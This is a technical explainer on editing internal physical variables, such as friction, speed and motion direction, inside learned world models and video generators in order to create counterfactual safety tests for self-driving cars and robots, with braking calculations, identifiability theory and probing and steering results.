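# Steering physical variables inside world models to generate safety tests for vehicles and robots

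## World models, their internal variables and the tests that road data cannot supply

A world model is a learned network that predicts how a scene will evolve, often given the actions of a vehicle or robot in that scene. For example, it might take a few seconds of video from a car's cameras and a braking command, and predict the seconds that follow. Developers use these predictions to plan actions, train control software and test safety. In a safety test, the driving or robot policy being tested, called the system under test, acts inside the predicted scene, and the tester records whether it crashes.

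The older tool for that job is the engineered simulator, whose programmers write its physics as equations with named parameters. Friction is one of these parameters, so a tester who wants an icy road lowers it. A world model learns from recordings instead, so its scenes can look like real streets without anyone modelling them by hand, but it has no friction parameter to change. Whatever it has learned about friction is somewhere in its internal state, the numbers that the network computes between input and output (also called the latent state or the activations). If some of these numbers encode speed, friction or the position of an object, a tester could change them while the model runs to generate a dangerous scene that nobody has recorded. This is called steering.

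The plan could fail if the internal state holds no separate quantity that corresponds to friction. It could also fail if the edited numbers form an off-manifold state, one unlike any the model produces from real input, because the resulting prediction may then mean very little.

### What a world model exposes for editing

The term "world model" is used loosely. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) identifies at least six kinds of research object called world models, from future-video predictors to engines for making synthetic training data. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines a world model by its function, which is to take a history of interaction and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions, and predict how the relevant parts of the environment may change. Under this definition, a video generator can count as a world model only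 if its video represents how an environment in which some agent has a task develops. Even then, it may not meet a tester's needs, because a video generator can reproduce motion without responding correctly to a specified intervention, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) points out in *Physical AI*.

Most experiments on steering use one of three designs, and these differ considerably in what a tester can access.

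The oldest of these is the recurrent model with a hidden state. The Dreamer family of agents uses a version called the recurrent state-space model, which *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes as a deterministic recurrent state h plus a stochastic latent variable z. At each step the network computes the new h from the previous h, the previous z and the last action. It then estimates z twice, once from h alone and once from h together with the new camera frame, and training pulls the two estimates towards each other. After training the model can therefore run without frames, sampling z from h alone, step after step. Such a sequence of predicted states is a rollout. For a would-be editor this design is the most convenient, because everything the model carries from one moment to the next passes through h and z. A change to either affects the whole later rollout, and during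 the rollout no real frame arrives to correct it. (If real frames do keep arriving, the correction step may simply undo the edit.)

Some video encoders predict features instead of pixels. Meta's V-JEPA hides regions of a video and trains a network to predict a learned numerical description of them. V-JEPA 2 adds a predictor, trained afterwards on robot recordings, that forecasts future features while taking the robot's actions into account. *Embodied Multimedia* (2026) credits this approach with requiring less computation and being more robust to visual distractions, since the model doesn't have to generate images. The lack of images also makes the result harder to inspect. The tester can edit feature vectors spread over image patches and time, but the model's output is more feature vectors. To find out whether the car stopped in the predicted scene, the tester needs either a separately trained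 decoder or a probe, which is a small, usually linear model trained to read a quantity from the internal state.

Most of the striking demonstrations come from video generators that remove noise step by step. Typically, an autoencoder compresses the video, a large network starts from random noise in the compressed form and cleans it over many passes, and a decoder turns the result into frames. An editor can change the starting noise, the partly cleaned video after each pass, or the activations inside the network during each pass. *Physical AI* separates physical time, which runs along the video, from denoising time, which runs along the passes, and an editor has to choose a point on both. Many generators clean a whole chunk of frames jointly, with every frame influencing every other, so an edit aimed at the third second of video can also alter the second before it. A tester who wants to change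 one thing in the present therefore has to take extra steps to keep the past fixed.

### Three ways to change a scene

A tester with any of these models can change what it predicts through a conditioning input, through a search, or through a direct edit.

A conditioning input is a control that the model was trained to accept from outside, such as a text prompt, an action or a scene layout. Most industrial systems, including Waymo's simulator, use such inputs. The advantage is that the model has learned from data that paired these controls with their results. However, a tester can only ask for what the control can express, and language is especially imprecise. *Physical AI* notes that one sentence may leave force, speed, contact and timing unspecified. The prompt "icy road" may well produce a road that looks icy, but it does not set the friction coefficient to 0.3 or guarantee that the cars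 in the video will slide as far as they should.

Search keeps the controls fixed and varies the model's latent variables, such as the z of a recurrent model or the starting noise of a generator, until the rollout contains a dangerous outcome. The tester supplies a danger score, and an optimiser looks for latent values that raise it, usually with a penalty on values that are improbable under the model. The tester finds a dangerous scene this way but does not choose its cause.

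A direct edit works in the opposite direction, from a named cause to an unknown outcome. Suppose a probe has found a direction d in the internal state along which friction appears to fall. The tester pauses the model at the chosen moment, replaces the state h with h + αd, where α sets the size of the change, and lets the rollout continue. If the edit works, it produces a counterfactual scenario in the strict sense, meaning a recorded or simulated scene replayed with one stated thing changed and the other starting conditions held fixed. But the network was not trained to accept such edits. *Physical AI* warns that a feature from which mass can be read may still mix mass with shape, and that an arbitrary change to one coordinate does not necessarily change mass in a meaningful way; both warnings also apply to friction.

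Using physical variables inside a world model to generate safety tests involves search and direct editing. The success of conditioned simulators is weak evidence that this will work, because a model that responds well to the controls it was trained on can still respond badly to changes in its internals.

### Why driving data runs short

The case for going to this trouble rests on arithmetic that Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, set out for the RAND Corporation in 2016. Let p be the chance of a given kind of failure in any one mile, and treat the miles as independent. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate lies below p, a fleet has to drive far enough that a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance if the rate were p. This gives

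n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a failure that happens once in 100 million miles, n is 300 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and got 275 million, which they translated into 12.5 years of driving for a hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the rate to within 20%, as opposed to bounding it, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

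These figures looked prohibitive in 2016, when Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gave the company's total as more than 200 million. Waymo's safety data page gives a more exact figure of 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June. By late October, the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, put the total above 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), a Chinese business-news item. The fleet has therefore covered the distance in the formula, but the formula applies only to a record with no events, and even one event increases the distance required.

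Road data is already quite informative about crashes overall. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies roughly 3 where about 58 were expected. A difference this large can reach statistical significance without billions of miles, so the argument that simulated tests are needed because total mileage is still too small relies on outdated figures.

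A better argument is that road data contain too few examples of particular combinations of conditions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pedestrian steps out at close range once in 100,000 miles, and that one mile in a hundred has a surface as slippery as packed snow. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 10 million miles, so 300 million miles contain about 30 examples. Showing that a car fails in fewer than 1% of such encounters takes 3/0.01, or 300, encounters without a failure, and therefore 3 billion miles. If the encounters must also involve darkness and an oncoming car, and one in twenty does, the figure rises to 60 billion. Independence is a crude assumption, since people walk less, and differently, when pavements are icy. Correcting for this could raise or lower the mileage, but will not make it practical.

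Some combinations are missing from the record altogether. Waymo says that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own data nor the human benchmark includes driving in snow, and more miles in Phoenix and Los Angeles will not change that. In July 2026 Waymo announced that its cars would soon start driving without a specialist at the wheel in Denver, where it snows, but the count of snowy miles there starts near zero. The miles are also spread over successive software versions, and the company decides separately whether each release candidate is ready.

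Replaying old recordings only partly fills the gap. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay in which the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car. If the system under test brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind still follows its recorded path. A closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change the scene it sees next, needs a model that can produce these reactions, and a world model is one candidate.

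### A car, a pedestrian and a slippery road

One small example is enough to show what a steered scene has to get right. A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and starts to brake with a pedestrian standing 30 m ahead. With the wheels at the limit of grip, friction slows the car at a rate μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². Setting the car's kinetic energy equal to the work done by friction gives a braking distance of

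d = v²/(2μg).

On dry asphalt, with μ at about 0.7, the car stops after 16.4 m and 2.2 seconds. At μ = 0.3, about the value for packed snow, it would need 38.2 m and 5.1 seconds, so it hits the pedestrian at about 7 m/s. The car stops in time only if μ is above about 0.38. These figures ignore reaction time; one second of delay adds 15 m, enough to cause a collision even on dry asphalt.

An edit that lowers friction from 0.7 to 0.3 must reproduce this change, but a rollout can look realistic without doing so. If the car in a steered rollout slides a little and stops after 25 m, most viewers would accept that as a slippery road. But that distance corresponds to a friction of about 0.46, so the test records a pass when a car at 0.3 would have collided.

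Friction is also a hard variable to find. A road with a thin film of ice and a damp one can look the same on video until the driver brakes. In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes in which the physics changes while the visible scene or the action stays nearly fixed. In one, a robot arm pushes a freestanding wall along the same path each time, and the floor's friction helps determine whether the wall slides or tips over. The researchers argue that there is no general reason to expect a model trained only to predict observations to represent such a quantity, and that its latent variables need not correspond to physical ones. In the braking example, the network may therefore have no usable value for friction when the tester wants to change it.

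### What a useful test case needs

A steered scene is worth something as a safety test if it meets five requirements:

1. The requested change occurs.
2. Nothing else changes at that instant.
3. The consequences are right.
4. The scene could happen.
5. A competent driver could survive it.

A tester must confirm the change with evidence other than the reading of the probe that guided the edit. Pushing the internal state along a probe's friction direction will lower that probe's friction reading whether or not the rest of the network simulates a slippery road. The car's deceleration in the rollout is better evidence, and it should fall from 6.9 to 2.9 m/s².

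Side effects of an edit can produce the expected outcome for the wrong reason. Suppose a car is moving at 15 m/s with a pedestrian 30 m ahead, and the edit lowers friction only to 0.5 but also raises the car's speed to 17.5 m/s. The car would have stopped after 23 m at its original speed, but it now needs 31 m and hits the pedestrian. The tester then wrongly attributes the collision to the road. To avoid this, the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian should be unchanged at the moment of the edit. Later differences between the original and steered scenes are what the test is meant to measure.

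To check the consequences, a tester needs a reference such as the formula above, preferably evaluated at more than one value of μ. Braking distance should vary as 1/μ over the whole range, and a model that is right at 0.7 and 0.3 may still be wrong in between. Doubling the car's mass is a useful control, because mass cancels out of the formula and the braking distance in this simple setting should not change.

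Changing one variable while holding everything else fixed can make a scene implausible. Snow lowers friction, but it also whitens the road, slows traffic and alters how people walk. A scene with the friction of packed snow and the appearance of dry asphalt in July changes only friction, but it will almost never occur. A tester can restrict the edit to cases where the hazard is hard to see, such as black ice, or can add snow along with its visible signs and accept that the test no longer isolates friction.

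Waymo compares its system's collision avoidance with that of a reference driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". By that kind of standard, the slippery version of the braking example is unfair, because no driver who only brakes can stop in 30 m from 15 m/s at μ = 0.3. It becomes fair if the driver had some warning of the surface, since a car that arrives at 13.3 m/s or less can stop in time. Steering may also avoid the crash if the next lane is empty. In the two seconds before impact, an idealised car that used all its grip to move sideways would shift by almost 6 m. A tester who skips this check can collect many crashes that no driver would have avoided, which don't help distinguish a good driving system from a bad one.

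## Theory: which counterfactual questions a learned model can answer

When a tester changes one thing in a scene and asks what follows, the question can have several meanings. In his theory of causality, the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes between prediction, intervention and counterfactual questions.

In the braking example, a car travels at 15 m/s with a pedestrian 30 m ahead. For a prediction, the tester supplies the first seconds of video and asks where the car will stop. The answer averages over everything that usually goes with such a scene, including what drivers do, so if drivers brake early on roads that look wet, wet roads may seem safe. For an intervention, the tester sets a variable, such as braking to full or friction to 0.3, regardless of what usually accompanies that value. Anything else the model has no information about, such as a slight slope, still varies over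 its usual range.

A counterfactual starts from an event that has already happened. Suppose a car braked on dry asphalt and stopped after 17.4 m, a metre further than it would have on a level road, because the road ran downhill at 4%. On packed snow, the same car on the same hill would have stopped after 44.1 m, compared with 38.2 m on a level road. To get the 44.1 m figure, the tester has to hold the slope fixed even though no camera recorded it.

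Interventions are enough to estimate how often a driving system crashes on snow. A tester needs the strict counterfactual to replay a particular near miss, or to say that the road surface caused a particular crash.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that developers of driving world models often present interventions as counterfactuals. Their main example is a recording in which a car emerges from a side street just after the model's input ends. If the recording vehicle had accelerated, the other car would still have emerged, but a model given only the earlier frames and the new trajectory has no evidence of it. The researchers built 186 such cases in CARLA, an engineered driving simulator, where they could rerun the same scene with a different action. Two driving world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, averaged between 0.24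 and 0.38 on a scale from 0 (the event is missing) to 1 (it matches the rerun).

The scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70 when the researchers gave the models the rest of the recording. Their method estimates the depth of each recorded pixel, moves the pixels to match where the camera would have been, and has the unchanged world model fill the gaps. Moving the pixels accounts for nearly all the gain in this score. The cases last one second and the other vehicles follow scripts, so the result is little evidence about longer scenes. The method also doesn't help much with friction, because it needs the new trajectory as an input, and a tester who changes friction wants to find out what that trajectory is.

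### Why recordings cannot settle the answer

Some disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a worn brake, are not visible on camera. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that, for these hidden disturbances, training on ordinary recordings cannot determine the answer to a counterfactual question, no matter how much data there is or how large the model is.

To see the idea of the proof, let U be a hidden disturbance that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and suppose that the outcome under the recorded action equals U. Under the alternative action, the outcome might equal either U or 1 − U. In both cases, the outcomes under each action are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the recordings have identical statistics. But if the recorded outcome was 0.9, the alternative outcome is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Telling the cases apart would require the outcomes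 of both actions under the same disturbance, and a recording never contains both.

Recordings do not determine a generator's counterfactuals, even if the generator has explicit random noise. To compute a counterfactual with such a generator, we infer the noise value that produced the recording, keep it, change the action and run the model again. But if we relabel the noise separately for each action, in any way that preserves its distribution, the relabelled generator fits the recordings equally well and can give different counterfactuals.

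A tester can steer a model by editing its internal state, then compare rollouts with and without the edit using the same random seed. However, training doesn't guarantee that the seed represents the same gust of wind in both rollouts. The average difference over many seeds is safer because it doesn't depend on how the rollouts are paired.

### When the observed outcome fills the gap

The same paper shows that physics often supplies the missing information. Its argument requires motion to be smooth and, more importantly, the action and the disturbance to act as separate forces. Over a short time h, the state s then changes by

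h[v(s, a) + b(s, ε)] + terms of order h²,

where v is the part that depends on the action a, and b the part that depends on the hidden disturbance ε. Replacing a with another action a′ changes v and leaves b alone. To first order, then, the change of action shifts the outcome by the same amount in every event, and an ordinary world model can predict that shift. The counterfactual estimate is

ẑ(a′) = z + μ(a′) − μ(a),

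where z is the outcome that was actually observed and μ(a) is the model's prediction from the same starting state under action a. The correction needs no retraining. As h shrinks, the share of the disturbance's variance left unexplained falls in proportion to h², and the paper proves that no method restricted to the same information can achieve a better worst-case rate.

The tests used rendered simulations of a robot hand, a ball in a cup, a reaching arm and a container of liquid. The measure was R², the share of variance in the true counterfactual outcome that the estimate explains. The correction raised R² from 38–46% to 86–96%. A predictor with the true simulator and the full starting state, but without the observed outcome, reached about 50%. The researchers had tuned the disturbances to account for roughly half of the variance, so the size of the gain partly reflects that choice. When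 they substituted the outcome of a different disturbance as a control, R² fell to 6% or lower, which shows that the correction uses the particular event.

The method fails when the disturbance scales the action. The paper measures this with a ratio,

ρ = Var[Y(a′) − Y(a)] / Var[Y(a′)],

where Y(a) is the outcome under action a and the variance is taken over disturbances. Below 1 the correction helps, and above 1 it does more harm than ignoring the observed outcome. The ratio was at most 0.033 when a fault added a constant offset to an actuator, about 2 when a fault multiplied the command, and between 1.5 and 1.9 for the motion of a block that a pusher might or might not touch.

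The paper lists braking on ice among its failures. Suppose a car coasts along a road of unknown friction and the tester asks how far it would have travelled under full braking. Coasting reveals almost nothing about grip, so the observed outcome doesn't differ from the model's prediction in any way that would be useful to carry over to the braking case. If four roads in five have a friction coefficient of 0.7 and the fifth has 0.3, a model that uses the average deceleration predicts a stopping distance of 18.5 m, but the car would have needed 38.2 m on the slippery road.

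### Changing speed or friction instead of the action

These theorems are about changing actions, but a tester who steers a world model may want to change speed or friction. The impossibility result also covers those changes, because the relabelling in the proof can differ between starting states. Recordings therefore don't determine which outcome at 20 m/s corresponds to a given outcome at 15 m/s.

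The correction only partly works when the tester changes the starting state from s to s′. The disturbance term no longer cancels, which leaves h[b(s′, ε) − b(s, ε)], a first-order error unless the hidden force is the same in both states. A hill pulls equally on a slow car and a fast one, so the correction still works for a change of speed. It doesn't work with a headwind, because air resistance grows with the square of the speed relative to the air, so the same gust slows a fast car more.

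When friction changes, the correction for a hill is exact over a short step but not over a whole stop. After a tenth of a second of full braking on dry asphalt, the car on the hill is going 0.04 m/s faster than it would on the level. The difference is the same on packed snow, so the correction is exact. Applied to the stopping distance on snow, however, the correction adds only the extra metre recorded on dry asphalt and gives 39.2 m, almost 5 m short of the true distance. The tester would have to apply it step by step instead. The paper doesn't chain counterfactuals over long periods, although reusing the correction did help its planners over three steps when a fault persisted, as a hill does.

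A more basic obstacle is that the formula needs predictions at both the old and the new friction, and a model with no friction input produces only one. Editing the model's internal state could produce the other, but only if the model has learned to represent friction.

### Physical parameters that the data do not reveal

A parameter is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data. The car that stopped after 17.4 m could have braked down a 4% slope with a friction coefficient of 0.7, or on a level road with a coefficient of 0.66. It would slow down the same way in both cases, so its motion doesn't identify the friction or the slope. On packed snow, the same car would take 44.1 m to stop on the slope and 38.2 m on the level road.

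Everyday driving is even less informative. Friction limits how hard a car can brake, but below that limit the driver sets the deceleration. A driver who brakes from 15 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 56 m to stop whether the friction coefficient is 0.7 or 0.3, because both surfaces allow harder braking. Unless the road looks icy, the two videos are effectively the same. A model can train on millions of such stops without any pressure to represent friction.

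Many driving world models have even less need to learn friction, because their action input is a trajectory. Vista, for instance, takes the car's future positions and generates the matching video. A tester who wants to simulate a skid must already know where the car slides. Such a model might still learn friction from the way other vehicles move, but it can't predict how friction changes the path of the car under test, because that path is an input.

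Thorpe and colleagues simulated scenes that hide physical differences of this kind. They think more passive video may not solve the problem, but they do not argue that such properties are unlearnable. A model may recover them from full access to the state, varied interventions, experiments designed to measure them, or strong prior knowledge of the physics.

### What the PokeWorld models learned

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information available in the data from what a model learns. In its simulated environment, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes identical-looking objects. Mass, drag and contact stiffness vary between episodes. Drag can be inferred from how quickly a gliding object slows, mass from how much a push changes its velocity, and stiffness almost entirely from the brief peak in contact force.

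The researchers first trained a separate estimator to recover each parameter from the sensor data, as a reference for how much information the data contained. Then they trained small world models on 4,000 episodes, varying the models' inputs and prediction targets, and fitted linear probes to the internal states. The table gives the R² of the probes' estimates during contact, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

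| Model receives | Model predicts, besides image features | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Nothing | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Nothing | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Reference estimator with all sensors | Not applicable | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

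The stiffness column shows that giving the model touch data as input did not make stiffness readable, but requiring it to predict touch did, even when touch was not among its inputs. Under a squared-error objective, a parameter is worth representing only if it changes the expected value of something the model has to predict, and stiffness hardly changes the images. Recordings from a real robot showed the same pattern. A probe could read the current contact force from an untrained network with an R² of 0.91. The R² fell below zero after training on visual targets alone, but was 0.88 when the targets included force.

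How far ahead the model predicts also matters, because velocity barely changes the next frame but clearly changes the sixteenth. In one comparison, adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised the score for reading position from 0.85 to 0.99 and the score for reading velocity from 0.30 to 0.64.

Drag is PokeWorld's closest equivalent to road friction, and its results pose the most difficulty for steering. From images of free glides alone, the reference estimator recovered drag almost perfectly (R² of 0.99). Drag could be read much less accurately from the fully equipped world model's internal state, yet that model's forecasts of glide distance changed with drag at almost exactly the right rate. A probe read drag almost perfectly from another version, trained with extra targets chosen to expose the parameters, but that version's forecast glides wrongly got longer as drag increased.

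Tan and colleagues found a milder form of this with mass. The extra targets raised the probe's reading from 0.10 to 0.48, but the predicted effect of a push still varied with mass only about a quarter as much as it should have. A probe can therefore find a direction in the internal state that hardly affects the forecasts, or affects them wrongly, and changing the state along that direction would not produce a trustworthy test. These models had about five million parameters and a two-dimensional world, so larger ones may do better. Experiments that edit internal states and compare the results with known outcomes would test this directly.

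### Actions that no driver took

Even when a model represents a variable well, it can make wrong predictions if the tester combines that variable with unfamiliar actions. A driving world model learns the distribution p(o′ | o, a) of the next observation o′ given the current observation o and the action a. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out that the learned distribution is reliable only for combinations of o and a that the drivers who collected the data produced. They call the lack of other combinations the action-coverage gap, and use it as the basis for a series of levels that a simulator must pass before its test results count as evidence. Safety tests tend to fall into this gap because testers want to know what happens when the system under test does something a careful driver would not.

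A toy example shows how bad the error can be. Suppose a car with speed v and brake setting b slows to v − 0.5b in each time step, and every driver near pedestrians sets b to 0.4v. The speed near pedestrians then always falls to 0.8v. A model that predicts this 20% drop near pedestrians regardless of braking fits the recordings perfectly. If a faulty driving system that fails to brake is tested in this model, the simulated car slows down anyway and the system passes.

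Real drivers vary their actions a little in the same state, but this only weakly limits a model's error on other actions. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) use σ² for the variation in the action once the state is fixed, scaled so that 1 means the action varies freely. They prove that for any error δ on the drivers' own actions, some model has exactly that error and an error of δ/σ² on freely varied actions. If σ is 0.1, the error on freely varied actions can be a hundred times the error on the drivers' own. If σ is 0, the recordings don't determine the response to other actions.

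The proof assumes linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and observations that contain the whole state. It shows only that such a bad model exists, and training may well find a better one. In the researchers' simulations, though, error on alternative actions was large when σ was 0 and shrank as the variation in actions grew. Error on the usual actions did not reveal the problem.

Driving data have a related gap in outcomes, because the dangerous situations they record mostly end with someone avoiding a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested Vista and a similar model, GEM, on dashcam clips that began up to two seconds before real collisions. Both often generated futures without a collision. Missing information may explain some of these failures, because the test gives a model only one starting frame and the camera car's trajectory, and a single frame doesn't show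 how fast anyone else is moving. It can't explain all of them, because the paper's own model, trained on thousands of crash clips as well as routine driving, anticipated collisions more faithfully from the same input.

Training on failures is the usual remedy. *ReSim* (2025) adds dangerous driving from an engineered simulator to the human logs, and *SAFER* (2026) lets partly trained agents fail in simulation while an expert labels the states they reach. Both methods widen the range of actions in the training data. However, anything a world model learns about skidding from simulated crashes comes from the simulator's friction model.

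### Position, speed and friction

The theoretical case for steering is strongest for position. It is visible in a single frame, probes can read it accurately, and driving logs contain pedestrians and cars in many places. A model can also answer the strict counterfactual if hidden conditions are much the same at the old and new positions. *Counterfactual World Models* tested this with a simulated boat in a hidden current. The ratio ρ was almost zero when the current varied over a thousand boat lengths, and rose to 0.49 when it varied over just more than one. On a road, moving a car a few metres sideways onto black ice would likewise change the hidden conditions.

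Learned models answer counterfactual questions about speed less reliably. Speed takes at least two frames to see, and a model trained to predict only the next frame may represent it poorly. Logs contain every ordinary speed, but drivers slow down near pedestrians, so the high speeds near pedestrians that testers care about are rare. After an edit makes the car faster, the model may brake it as a human driver would have done, even if the system under test would not brake.

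The case for trusting a learned model's counterfactual answers is weakest for friction, because ordinary driving rarely reveals it, a model that takes trajectories as input may not need it, and it scales the effect of the brakes. The PokeWorld results suggest that it would help to record hard braking and skids on many surfaces, feed the model brake commands instead of trajectories, and train it to predict wheel slip as well as video, since supplying wheel-slip data only as an input may not be enough. A model trained this way might answer the interventional question of how far a car slides at a friction coefficient of 0.3. To predict how one recorded stop would have gone on snow, the tester would also need to know how much grip the original road had, which can't be determined from a recording of gentle braking.

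## Reading and steering physical variables in pretrained video models

Tan and colleagues trained the small PokeWorld models in a world designed around mass, drag and stiffness. A tester would more likely start with a large video model pretrained on ordinary footage. Several groups have looked for physical quantities inside such models, and a few have tried to change them. Probes read speed, direction and even gravity quite well, but steering has been much less successful. The best steering result in generated video is making a ball roll right instead of left, and none of the experiments described here tested friction.

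### From a labelled scene to a steered one

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. **Render scenes with known physics.** Real footage rarely comes with exact speeds, so researchers render a few hundred short clips in an engineered simulator and store the true value of each quantity. They also vary things like colour and starting position, so that a probe can't use them as a substitute.
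2. **Record the activations.** Most large video models are transformers. A transformer cuts a clip into small blocks of space and time, represents each block by a list of numbers called a token, and updates all the tokens in a series of layers. The researcher runs every clip through the model and saves the tokens after each layer.
3. **Fit a probe.** A linear regression finds weights w and a constant b that bring w · h + b as close as possible to the true speed, where h is the saved activation, often an average over tokens. The researcher scores the probe on clips it has not seen. Refitting it on shuffled labels should give an R² near zero or below.
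4. **Take its direction.** The vector d = w/‖w‖ has length 1 and points the way in which the probe's reading rises fastest. Some researchers skip the probe, run the model on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, and average the differences between their activations.
5. **Add it during a new run.** At a chosen layer, h becomes h + αd, and the later layers continue from there.
6. **Compare with controls.** These include the same run without the push, the push in reverse, and a push of equal size in a random direction, which *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses when testing what drives the choices of trained agents. If the random push works just as well, the model is only reacting to being disturbed.

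The probe that supplied the direction can't serve as a control, because after the edit it reads

w · (h + αd) + b = (w · h + b) + α‖w‖.

The increase depends only on α and the probe's own weights.

### Why a readable variable may have no effect

Suppose a model's internal state contains two numbers, p and q, that both track a car's speed. In real videos they match, apart from a little noise. The layers that predict the next frame use only p, while q is a by-product of an earlier calculation. If q is the less noisy of the two, a probe will put most of its weight on q and estimate speed almost perfectly. A tester who pushes along the probe's direction to raise the speed from 15 to 20 m/s then mostly changes q. The probe reads 20, but the predicted car continues at about 15. The edit also creates a state that no real video would produce, because p and q no longer match.

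This can happen even when probe scores are high. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four versions of a world model on a simulated pushing task. Probes read the state of the scene from all four with an R² of 0.89 or 0.90, yet the task success rate ranged from 49% to 93%.

The layer with the best probe score may also be the wrong place to intervene. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied the video generators WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. They obtained the internal states for real clips by running each generator's noise-removal process backwards, from the clean clip to noise. They then trained probes to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones, such as clips where an object vanishes behind a screen. The probes worked best fairly deep in the networks, at block 22 of 30 in WAN.

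The researchers then generated new videos while adding random noise to one block at a time, and measured how far their probes' plausibility score for the finished video dropped. The score dropped most when the noise was added around blocks 3 to 5 in WAN, in the first few blocks of CogVideoX, and at both ends of LTX. The blocks where physics is easiest to read are therefore not the ones most sensitive to noise.

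That is only indirect evidence about steering. Random noise doesn't change a physical variable in a chosen direction, and noise in an early block passes through more blocks afterward, so it may do more harm for reasons unrelated to physics. Esmati and colleagues call the causal evidence partial. Still, a tester has little reason to expect the largest effect from editing the layer with the highest probe score.

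The same paper claims that generators contain physical knowledge that their videos fail to show. If so, a tester might be able to correct bad physics in a video by drawing on better physics inside the model. Part of the evidence is that probes of the compressed video performed at chance while probes of the generator's activations did well. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, disputes this inference because a linear probe may miss information that isn't stored in a linearly readable form. Ghorbani used a fixed calculation, with no training, to measure the size of local changes between frames in the same kind of compressed video. A probe given these measurements picked the impossible clip from a matched pair 78% of the time.

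Ghorbani also tested models that generate human movement from text. At every step, such a model uses its activations to compute an estimate of the finished motion, so the physics of that estimate can serve as a comparison. When both probes were tuned equally carefully, adding the activations improved predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01. For the speed at which a jumping body falls, one model's activations added about 0.08 in R² in the early steps, but this advantage faded as the estimate improved. These models generate human movement rather than road scenes, but the results give little support to the idea that models hold a lot of correct physics that is missing from their output.

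### Motion direction in video encoders

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines how two video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, represent motion. Unlike V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE-v2 learned by filling in the pixels of hidden regions. One of the test sets had 392 clips of a ball crossing a floor in a straight line, in eight directions and at seven speeds. The simulated floor had no friction, so these clips could not show whether the encoders represent friction.

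Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through the network, around layer 8 of 24 in the smallest V-JEPA 2. In earlier layers, information about direction is spread across the image, and no single patch holds enough to read it reliably. The ability to separate possible from impossible clips appears at the same depth, where accuracy jumps from about 50% to between 85% and 95% in V-JEPA 2. Blocking attention between nearby patches and moments in these layers cut the R² for direction from 0.97 to 0.14 but barely changed image classification accuracy. The encoder therefore needs this local attention to work out direction.

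An engineered simulator stores direction as an angle or a pair of velocity components. To test whether the encoders store it as compactly, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe to read direction from the activations, removed the dimensions it used, and repeated the process until a new probe could no longer detect direction. They had to remove roughly 40 to 50 dimensions at the depth where direction first appears, and up to 80 near the output. Editing one copy of the variable therefore leaves dozens of others unchanged. The dimensions for direction also overlap with those for judging possible and impossible clips no more than random dimensions would, so an edit to direction need not carry over to everything else the encoder computes about the scene's physics.

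Their steering test accounted for the redundancy. They fitted a series of steering probes on 240 clips and tested on 103 others. For each test clip, they changed the activations at layer 8 so that all the steering probes would read 90° at once, and left the remaining dimensions alone. They then read the direction with a separate probe trained only on the test clips. Before the edit, its reading was on average 82.9° from the target. Editing with one to five probes left the error above 50°, and editing with 20 reduced it to 11.9°. Each probe reads both a sine and a cosine, so 20 probes cover about 40 of the layer's 1,024 dimensions.

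The separate probe was not used to choose the edit, so the result is not merely circular. But the probe reads the same layer that the researchers edited. The measurement did not include V-JEPA 2's later layers or the predictor that forecasts its future features, so it does not show whether the model would go on to predict a ball moving in the new direction. An error of 12° would also be large on a road, where a car that far off course would end up about 6 m to the side after 30 m.

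*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports steering a smaller model, a 12-layer VideoMAE, with a single direction for plausibility instead of motion. A probe at layer 5 distinguished possible from impossible clips with 70% accuracy, hardly better than a probe at the first layer. Adding the probe's direction to every token with α = 5 raised the average probability of "impossible" to 1, and α = −5 lowered it to 0.

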